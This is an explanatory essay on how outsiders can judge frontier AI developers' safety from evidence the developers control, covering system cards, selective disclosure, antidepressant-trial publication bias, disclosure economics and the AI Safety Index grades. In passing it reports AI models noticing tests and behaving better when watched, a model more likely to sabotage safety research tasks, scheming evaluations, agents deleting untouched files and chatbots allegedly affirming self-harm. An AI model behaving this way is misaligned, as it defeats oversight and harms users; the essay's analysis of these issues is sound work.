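# How to judge an AI developer's safety posture from evidence the developer controls

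## What a safety posture is and who controls the evidence for it

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems. Governments, business customers, insurers and ordinary users all have reason to ask how well these companies handle the dangers of their systems. Someone might use a model to plan a cyberattack, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) might delete files that nobody told it to touch, or a thief might copy the model. Most of the available answers come from the companies, which run most of the tests, write most of the reports and usually decide how much outside testers get to see.

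A developer's safety posture is its company-wide ability and readiness to find, limit and respond to serious risks from its AI systems. Ability depends on resources such as test suites, security engineers and monitoring software. Readiness is whether the company would act on their findings when doing so is expensive, for instance by delaying a launch.

A developer's safety posture is different from the safety of a single model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. (Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have some stake in the proposal.) A company typically has many models, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with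 wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who checks only the flagship model can miss a riskier one. Settings also change after a test, and a new tool or a looser filter can alter how the same model behaves. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Good protection around the public product does little if a thief can take the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a poorly guarded server and run them without any protection.

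The gap between model and company is probably widest for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the jobs such models do: AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's own infrastructure. Outsiders cannot test a model they have no access to. A company can also be safer than tests of its model suggest. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities, so an alarming test result does not automatically count against the developer.

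### The documents

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, states that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that it keeps more reliably to what people intend and authorise. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. An outsider cannot simply rerun the comparison, because the tasks are OpenAI's own. OpenAI also acknowledges as a limitation that models can notice when they are being tested. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can meet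 this requirement.

A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI describes it, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in either of two cases. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. That is fairly specific, but OpenAI's staff still decide how many systems count as "many". SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

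Regulators and the public receive different incident reports. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The public has no right to see these filings, which are exempt from the state's public records act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Instead, the public often gets an account that the company writes for its own website. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, dated 20 July 2026, OpenAI describes failures that its existing tests had not caught, which occurred during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused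 access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Although the account reflects poorly on the company's tests, OpenAI chose every detail in it.

In a company survey, an outside body writes the questions and the developer answers them. The main example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which has a panel of experts grade nine developers. The index's survey has 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. Five companies replied. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that did not.

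Finally, there are reports by third-party assessors, which are people or organisations outside the developer that examine its models, safeguards or practices. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, collected non-public information from each company, and reported on the risk from AI agents working inside those companies.

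### Four points of control

A developer can shape the evidence for its safety posture by deciding whether to run a test, whether to release the result, how and when to present it, and which outsiders may investigate and publish.

When a developer publishes no results for a safety test, outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped the test or withheld the results. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which appear to be the ordinary models with more computing power spent on each answer, illustrate the problem. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 said that it had not rerun its safety evaluations on the Pro setting because results from the ordinary version were "strong proxies", though it did measure biological capabilities separately. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Pro alongside a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) found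 no public safety results for the Pro version and could not establish whether OpenAI had tested it privately. They corrected their post after readers pointed out the likely relation between the two models and the earlier precedents. OpenAI's reasoning may well have been sound here too.

A withheld result is easier to spot when the company mentions the test. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no system card. Nolan (2025) reported that the company said it had evaluated the model internally but had given no details. Readers had only xAI's word that testing took place, and no information about how the model performed.

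Presentation covers both wording and timing. The Norwegian research laboratory Simula compared Anthropic's system card for two of its 2026 models with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* credits Anthropic with reporting that safety had worsened in some respects, but finds that the company did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The analysis also finds comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. On timing, Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without its safety report, which was still missing on 9 April, about two weeks after people began using the model.

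Finally, the developer controls access. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got four days. The standard SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Permission to publish matters as much as time. METR says earlier arrangements with companies required it to submit certain evaluation reports for their approval.

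Developers sometimes disclose bad news despite this control. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was weeks from release. The company could have withheld the finding until launch, though a warning about exceptional capability can also serve as advertising. Control over the evidence is a concern even if nobody lies, because true results can mislead when whoever selects them favours the good ones. Researchers have measured this effect in antidepressant trials.

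### Evidence sorted by who controls it

It helps to sort evidence by how much of the process the developer controls.

| Class of evidence | Examples | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the developer | System cards, safety frameworks, its own accounts of incidents | Nearly everything, within what the law requires |
| Supplied by the developer to outsiders | Survey answers, confidential filings to a regulator, internal figures given to an assessor | Which facts to hand over and how to put them |
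| Produced by outsiders with the developer's permission | Tests of unreleased models, attempts to break internal safeguards | Who gets in and for how long, and sometimes what they may publish |
| Produced by outsiders without permission | Tests of public models, victims' reports, court filings, leaks | Little, apart from which models it makes public |

The classes apply to claims more than to documents, because most documents mix them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes a test in which the UK government's AI institute found the model about seven times more likely than its older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Outsiders produced that number with Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic wrote the document that reports it. METR's report likewise combines METR's own tests with facts it got from the companies, and the two deserve different amounts of trust even when they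 appear in the same paragraph.

Outsiders can produce evidence without the developer's permission, sometimes almost by accident. Mahajan and a co-author spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The scores were noticeably higher than they expected, and they found no published safety results for the Pro version to check them against. The Future of Life Institute describes wrongful-death suits in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. No developer would have chosen to produce this evidence, but that doesn't make it true. The claims in a lawsuit are allegations until a court tests them, and plaintiffs have interests of their own.

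More independent sources also tend to know less. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's statements may draw on extensive inside access but come with a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict often lack the access they need to assess the risk. For example, someone testing a public chatbot can't learn from it how the company guards its weights. The table therefore doesn't rank evidence from worst to best. An honest, detailed system card can be more informative about a company's internal safeguards than any number of independent tests of its public product.

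### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, and a careful outsider would want them to. The clearest reason is security, since a full description of a safeguard helps people get around it, and a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon is itself dangerous. Publishing test questions also spoils the test, because later models may train on the answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece summarised by UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), argues for maximum transparency about the purpose and method of an evaluation while keeping hazardous datasets and methods of defeating safeguards private. It calls this "selective disclosure", a term that implies nothing about motive.

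Another reason to withhold evidence is to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that the share of computing power a developer devotes to internal use could reveal its research strategy, and might push competitors to speed up their own work. A third reason is to protect personal data, since a full account of an incident may contain users' private conversations, and a file on a whistleblower's complaint may identify the whistleblower. The law permits much of this withholding. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 lets developers redact their transparency documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

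Withholding safety details does not by itself prove that a developer's safeguards are weak, since a company with excellent safeguards has as much reason as a careless one to keep the details from attackers. Nondisclosure is also very common. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that of 13 AI agents with frontier levels of autonomy, only four disclosed any safety evaluations. It seems unlikely that the makers of the other nine were all hiding serious problems.

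Legitimate reasons for withholding information can also provide cover for self-serving ones. Charnock and colleagues say that a developer may not want to reveal how little human oversight its internal models get, because this could attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. An outsider who sees a gap in a report cannot tell why the developer left it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. What the public learns then depends partly on the third party's terms, and some assessors have written rules for this. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If it redacts anything, it publishes a redaction statement, which says whether the redactions materially affect its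 conclusions. Readers who trust the assessor can then accept a gap without having to guess how much it matters.

How much each kind of evidence should change a careful reader's judgment is still an open question. OpenAI's result on 54,000 private tasks should count for something, and so should a biology assessment that the assessor had only four days to complete. How much each should count depends on how likely it is that a company with a much weaker safety posture could have produced the same evidence.

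## How selective disclosure distorts a judgement, measured in antidepressant trials

Selective disclosure is the release of only part of the relevant evidence. Its effect is usually impossible to measure because researchers can't see what was withheld. Antidepressants are an exception. Drug companies publish trials in medical journals for doctors to read, but they must also report them to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the journal and FDA records for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004.

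### What the journals left out

The FDA's files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Each trial compared a drug with a placebo and had a primary outcome, the measure the company had named in advance to test whether the drug worked. The team noted the FDA's verdict on each trial and then looked for a matching journal article. If they found none, they contacted the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter, before counting the trial as unpublished.

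The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that, in the team's opinion, presented them as positive, and three were published as not positive. A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful.

None of the 11 recast trials showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Each article presented a different, positive result as the main one. Two articles reported the primary outcome less prominently, and nine omitted it.

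Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They used an effect size, which is the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the spread of results among patients. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For all the drugs together, the effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. The inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%.

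Their figures also allow a rough split of the 0.10 gap between unpublished trials and flattering write-ups. In the FDA's data, the trials published in journals had an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for the unpublished ones. Leaving trials out therefore explains about 0.06 of the gap, and flattering write-ups of the published trials explain about 0.04.

Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team pooled its trials, so a reader of the journals would have been right that the drugs worked but wrong about how well. The study does not show that anyone set out to deceive. The team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, and the effect on readers is the same either way. The count of unpublished trials is probably a little too high, because the team ignored articles that covered several trials at once. The study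 looked only at whether the drugs worked, not at how fully companies reported side effects.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive, 15 out of 30, and all 15 reached a journal. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, seven appeared with their results plainly stated, six did not appear, and two appeared only inside a combined article with a positive headline result. Plain reporting of unsuccessful trials had thus risen to 47%, from 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 trials out of 37, a slightly different count from the 3 out of 36 in the 2008 paper.)

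The combined article shows how presentation can make failed trials look successful. It pooled two failed trials of the same drug and used a method other than the primary one to account for patients who dropped out. The pooled result was significant and appeared in the abstract, while the two separate failures first appeared on the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the primary results in the FDA's files, they found no significant benefit.

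For the newer drugs as a group, the effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so the inflation was about half what it had been. It fell to roughly zero when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, though this restriction also removes many of the unsuccessful results and so makes the journals look better. The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Medical journals began to require advance registration of trials in 2005, and a 2007 US law made public registration compulsory for many trials. The team thinks these rules played a major part, but accepts that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change without them.

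### Why the measurement needed the FDA's files

Nobody could have calculated these figures from the journals alone. The best-known statistical test for missing studies is the funnel plot, a graph of each trial's result against its size or precision, which looks lopsided if small trials with poor results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* draws these graphs for the published trials in the 2008 study and finds no visible sign of missing trials for any of the 12 drugs. A likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so their absence left no gap at the small end of the graph.

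The FDA's files could serve as a yardstick because the FDA receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts and the raw data afterwards. Having the plan in advance prevents a company from later concealing that the trial took place or replacing the primary outcome with one that came out better. The company must report results by the methods it specified beforehand, and the FDA's own statisticians reanalyse the raw data.

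Outsiders also had to be able to see the files. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The evidence already existed, but it didn't help most doctors while it was held in a government archive.

### Why silence ought to give a seller away

Two economists argued in 1981 that, in theory, selective disclosure should not mislead sensible readers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may stay quiet but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale.

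Suppose buyers at first assume an unlabelled box is average and pay for 50 apples. A seller with 100 apples would be underpaid, so he labels his box, as does every other seller with more than 50. Buyers now realise that unlabelled boxes hold at most 50 apples, about 25 on average, and cut their offer. Sellers with between 26 and 50 apples then have a reason to label theirs, the offer falls again, and this continues until the only unlabelled boxes are empty. A vague label does not help either. If a seller claims "at least six apples", buyers conclude he has exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more.

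Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a more general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he withholds, so his best response is to reveal everything that matters to their decision, including bad news, a result economists call unravelling.

The unravelling argument assumes that readers can verify a great deal. Milgrom notes that buyers in his model can verify each fact about the product and also the statement "I have reported everything I know", but readers of a system card can't do this. If unravelling did work for AI companies, a developer that left a safety test out of its system card would suffer as much as if it had published a failure, and outsiders would hardly need inspectors.

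### Where the argument fails

Unravelling fails when readers don't know whether there is anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argues that company managers can keep quiet about such things as earnings forecasts because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no information.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how developers with bad safety scores can hide among those that never ran the test. Suppose that 1,000 developers would score anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Half of them never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't, and their true scores average 50. If readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers, a developer that ran the test gains by publishing only when its score is above that average. The average settles at about 41. About 207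 tested developers score below this and stay silent, and their average of about 21, combined with the 500 untested developers' average of 50, gives 41. Even if only 1% of developers had skipped the test, those with scores below about 9 would still hide them.

Outsiders are in roughly this position with GPT-5.4 Pro, since they don't know whether OpenAI has separate safety results for it.

Disclosure can also cost too much to be worthwhile. Grossman considers an extreme case in which proving a product's quality costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products. No seller then offers proof, and buyers treat all sellers alike. When proof costs less, sellers with weaker products can still do better by staying silent. If labelling a box of apples costs as much as ten apples, and everyone with more than 20 apples labels theirs, the unlabelled boxes hold ten on average.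 A seller with 15 apples then gets the value of ten by staying silent, but keeps only five by labelling. For an AI developer, the main drawback of disclosure is what a detailed report would reveal to attackers or competitors.

Grossman suggests a warranty as a way round this. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down, which would be expensive for a maker of bad cars. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for harm. That promise would be worth less for the worst accidents, because their cost might exceed what the company could pay.

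Finally, readers may be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. One player chose whether to reveal private information to another, who then had to act with or without it. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to react, and on average they predicted those reactions correctly. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough when they were told nothing.

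This happened without repeated feedback, which is a serious problem for readers of safety reports, who rarely get any. A shopper who keeps opening disappointing boxes learns to distrust blank labels, but someone who reads a system card seldom finds out what the developer left out. Doctors seem to have been in the same position, since Turner and colleagues write that researchers and clinicians were once barely aware of selective reporting.

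### Five passes out of how many?

How much a set of true results can mislead depends on how many tests the developer ran and how it chose which ones to publish. In a simple example, a sound developer passes each safety test with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.6, and the result of one test does not affect the next. A reader starts out thinking the developer is equally likely to be sound or unsound, then sees five published passes.

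The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this evidence supports soundness. It is the probability of the evidence if the developer is sound, divided by its probability if the developer is unsound. If the developer was equally likely to be sound or unsound before the evidence, a ratio of R means the probability that it is sound is now R/(R + 1).

A sound developer that ran only five tests would pass all five with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.590, and an unsound one with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. The ratio is 0.590 ÷ 0.078, or about 7.6, so passing all five raises the chance that the developer is sound to 7.6 ÷ 8.6 = 88%.

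Now suppose that the developer ran ten tests, and that it always publishes five passes when it has them and never mentions the other tests. The reader sees the same five passes whether the developer passed five tests or all ten, so the reader needs the probability of at least five passes in ten. For a sound developer this is 0.9999. For an unsound one, adding the probabilities of exactly five through exactly ten passes gives 0.201 + 0.251 + 0.215 + 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.834. The ratio is about 1.2, and the chance of soundness is 1.2 ÷ 2.2 = 55%, so the five passes are very weak evidence of soundness even though all of them are genuine.

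By comparison, suppose a developer publishes all ten results, nine passes and one failure. The failure could be any of the ten, so the probability of this record is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.387 for a sound developer and 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 = 0.0403 for an unsound one. The ratio is about 9.6, so the chance that the developer is sound is 9.6 ÷ 10.6 = 91%.

| What the developer did | Probability if sound | Probability if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is sound, from even odds |
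|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran five tests, published five passes | 0.590 | 0.078 | 7.6 | 88% |
| Ran ten tests, published five passes as it always does when it can | 0.9999 | 0.834 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Ran ten tests, published nine passes and one failure | 0.387 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 91% |

A complete record of nine passes and one failure is therefore better evidence of soundness than a selection of five passes. It would be better evidence even if the five passes were a complete record, because its four additional passes outweigh the failure.

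Milgrom's result for buyers who can take in only a limited number of facts matches the middle row of the table. The salesman shows them his best facts, and they assume the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If every fact shown is a pass, the rest could still be passes or failures.

If the developer had room to publish every pass, however, a suspicious reader who knows that there were ten tests would infer that the other five were failures. Each failure divides the ratio by four (0.1 against 0.4), so five of them reduce it from 7.6 to about 0.007, and the chance of soundness falls below 1%. Another reader may not know how many tests there were. If five and ten are equally likely, and the developer publishes five passes whenever it has them, the ratio for this reader is (0.590 + 1.000) ÷ (0.078 + 0.834), or about 1.7, which gives a 64% chance of soundness. This is much closer to the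 pessimistic estimate of 55% than to the trusting estimate of 88%, so even a moderate suspicion that there were more tests removes most of the value of the published passes.

### How to read silence

By the same arithmetic, silence counts against a developer to the extent that an unsound developer would be more likely to stay silent than a sound one. If sound developers would stay silent 20% of the time and unsound ones 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.25, and a reader who started at even odds would drop to a 20% probability that the developer is sound. If sound developers would instead stay silent 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.75 and the probability drops only to 43%. In any real case these percentages are guesses, so it is often more honest to give a range than a single figure.

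The reasons unravelling fails suggest what to look for when guessing at an undisclosed result. Silence is more suspicious when the developer is known to have the result. xAI said that it had tested Grok 4 internally but gave no details, which ruled out the innocent explanation that it had nothing to report. Silence is less suspicious when publication would be dangerous, but a developer can often state whether a model passed without describing the test, so a sound developer has less reason to omit the verdict than to omit the method.

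A company's silence is only weak evidence against it when most companies are silent, as most of the agent makers in the Cambridge study were. If nearly all developers started publishing their safety results, the few that didn't would look much worse, even if nothing had changed inside them.

It would therefore be a mistake either to count every missing result as a failure or to ignore missing results as uninformative. Anyone who grades companies from public documents has to decide how to count them, and that decision can change the grade.

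### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

An AI developer, like a drug company, has a financial interest in the results and controls most of what people read about them. It can mislead readers by leaving out a test or by placing a poor result where few will notice it, and both practices contributed substantially to the inflation in the antidepressant trials. The understated regressions that Simula found in Anthropic's system card are a milder case than the 11 recast trials because Anthropic did report the regressions, but the effect on a hurried reader may be similar.

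The biggest difference is that AI developers don't register their planned safety tests with a regulator before they know the results, so outsiders cannot count the missing ones as Turner's team did. The closest substitute is a developer's own safety framework. If the developer commits to a test there but reports no result for it in the system card, a reader can at least tell that the result is missing. A framework is a much weaker check than the FDA's files, because the developer writes it, can revise it and usually doesn't fix the exact method in advance.

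AI safety tests are also less standardised than the antidepressant trials. The trials all compared a drug with a placebo and measured symptoms of depression, under protocols that followed international guidelines, so the team could combine them into a single effect size. The results of a biology exam, a simulated cyberattack and a count of misbehaviour on coding tasks can't be averaged in a comparable way. A pass also has no fixed meaning when developers set their own thresholds.

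The ten-test example also assumes that the tests are independent, but several tests of one model may share a blind spot. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, it might pass them all. Five passes would then be worth less than 7.6, even if they were the complete record.

Repeating a software test is usually much cheaper than repeating a clinical trial, so a developer can more easily try several versions and report the best. But outsiders can test a public model themselves, whereas a doctor who doubted a journal article could hardly repeat the trial.

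The 32% from the antidepressant study therefore can't be used to estimate how much a system card overstates its model's safety. The true figure could be larger or smaller, and it probably varies between companies. To estimate it, someone would have to compare the published results with the developer's full internal record and be able to confirm that the record is complete.

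## Grades from public evidence in the AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives AI developers letter grades for safety. The fourth edition was published in July 2026. Nearly all of its evidence is public, so the index is a good test of how much an outsider can learn from material that the companies mostly control.

### How the institute produced the grades

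The index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It has 37 indicators, which are specific topics such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. They fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests of the company's flagship model for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
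- Current Harms (9): results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published framework.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): what the company publishes and how it responds to proposed regulation.

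The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the incidents that came to light later that summer. Besides the companies' own documents, the staff used news reports, benchmark results from outside groups, and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. They arranged the evidence in sheets with a column for each company. Under biological and chemical risk, the sheets list nine tests and checks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including a virology exam with 350 unpublished questions, and "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek's V4.

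Seven outside reviewers, most of them university professors, then graded the companies. Each reviewer covered only the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. They judged each company against a fixed standard rather than its rivals, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute converted the letters to points (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 2.0 for a C, 1.0 for a D and 0 for an F, with a plus or minus changing the score by about 0.3). It averaged the reviewers' points within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

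The overall score is the average of six domain averages, so the four indicators on safety frameworks together count as much as the ten on information sharing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how closely the reviewers agreed. Small gaps between companies mean very little. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, and if one reviewer changed a grade by a full letter in a domain that all seven graded, a company's overall score would move by about 0.02. The shift would be larger in a domain with fewer graders.

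The reviewers may also be stricter than most experts. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. This might help explain why no company got more than a D+ for Existential Safety. Strictness is a less convincing explanation for why one company ranks above another, since the reviewers applied the same standards to all nine.

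### The grades and the reviewers' reasons

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- | F |
| Current Harms | B- | C | C | F | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D | F |
| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | B | C | C- | F | F |
| Information Sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D | D- |
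| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) | F (0.47) |

Of the other four companies, Meta scored 1.32 (D+), Z.ai 0.88 (D-), Alibaba Cloud 0.87 (D-) and Mistral 0.33 (F).

The reviewers thought Anthropic had the most detailed safety framework. One of them praised its tests of whether models can carry out AI research by themselves or scheme against their developers. Only Anthropic published both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and a full description of how its models should behave. But the reviewers complained that it had no independent audit, that it described its danger thresholds in words rather than numbers, and that some of its military work was questionable.

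Two reviewers judged that OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks, and the institute credits it with varied outside testing. OpenAI's main weakness in governance was that its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on whether safeguards are adequate. The reviewers also took account of the lawsuits over self-harm. Google DeepMind got credit for its watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, and for matching its security measures to levels of risk. But the institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a launch without top executives' agreement.

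xAI and DeepSeek both failed, for rather different reasons. xAI has published a framework and some test results, and the reviewers found parts of its analysis of threats useful. However, nothing in the framework ties crossing a threshold to a decision about release, and xAI reported no tests of its model's ability to do AI research. The reviewers also cited reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale. DeepSeek had much less to grade. It has published no framework, governance structure or whistleblowing policy, and its models did badly on the public safety benchmarks.

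According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model that the reviewers graded. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. (The sheet for Google does list preliminary results from an outside laboratory's trial, taken from its report on an earlier model.) Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its own safety tests. Outsiders who had tested a model were often paid by the developer or lacked a clear right to publish.

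### What DeepSeek's silence could mean

The main weakness of the Future of Life Institute's method, which the institute acknowledges, is that companies control what they disclose. This makes it hard to tell a company with poor transparency from one with poor practices. The institute also can't verify individual claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important topics for lack of evidence, such as how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, which they rarely disclose.

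DeepSeek's V3.2, a model from December 2025, is a simple example of the first problem. In its technical report, Liu, Mei and colleagues' *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company claims that the model performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. The report covers performance thoroughly, with results from nearly 20 benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, coding, web search and software tool use. It also discloses that the model drafted 500 solutions to each problem in a programming olympiad. The report mentions "human alignment" training in passing, but it doesn't mention any safety tests. The limitations it lists are gaps in knowledge, inefficiency and difficulty with complex tasks.

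DeepSeek either released V3.2 without testing it for dangerous capabilities or tested it and kept the results private. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concludes that outsiders can't know which. It argues that skipping the tests would have been extremely irresponsible, even though V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, and anyone who has them can strip out the safeguards. A company that discovers a dangerous capability after such a release can't recall the model.

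DeepSeek might also have shown its results to the Chinese government but not to the public. Chinese rules require companies that offer AI services to the public to do security assessments and file information with regulators. But these filings might not cover the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, because the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses them.

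DeepSeek's silence looks more suspicious when compared with OpenAI's disclosures than with those of other Chinese developers. OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5, so if V3.2 really was comparable, DeepSeek should have had something to report. But silence is common among Chinese developers, and the index's evidence on biological risk has no details of tests for Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. A reader could reasonably count the missing results against DeepSeek while remaining unsure whether the company had done any testing.

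Six months after V3.2, the index's reviewers faced the same gap for V4 and gave DeepSeek an F for Risk Assessment. The grade is a fair judgement of what DeepSeek has shown the public, but readers can't tell from it what the company does in private.

Open weights let outsiders supply some of the missing evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek's V4 on cloud servers to measure its capabilities, and checked its own setup by reproducing the company's published score on a set of hard science questions. Someone with enough computing power could run safety tests in the same way. This partly supports Mistral, which told Axios that the index penalises open models even though customers can add their own controls and outsiders can examine the models. But tests by outsiders after a release can't inform the decision to release, and they reveal little about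 how the company made that decision.

### How much disclosure itself is worth

Because the index gives marks for publishing, a company could earn a better grade than an equally careful one that publishes less. We can check this by recalculating the overall scores from the institute's published letter grades, leaving out the Information Sharing domain. Anthropic's six grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, an average of 2.55. Without the 3.3 for Information Sharing, the average is 2.40.

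| Company | Published score | Average of six letters | Average without Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 |

For all nine companies, the averages of the letter grades in the third column are 0.06 to 0.31 lower than the published scores because of rounding. The institute calculated its scores from exact domain averages and seems to round down when it converts numbers to letters. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the scorecard shows a C+.

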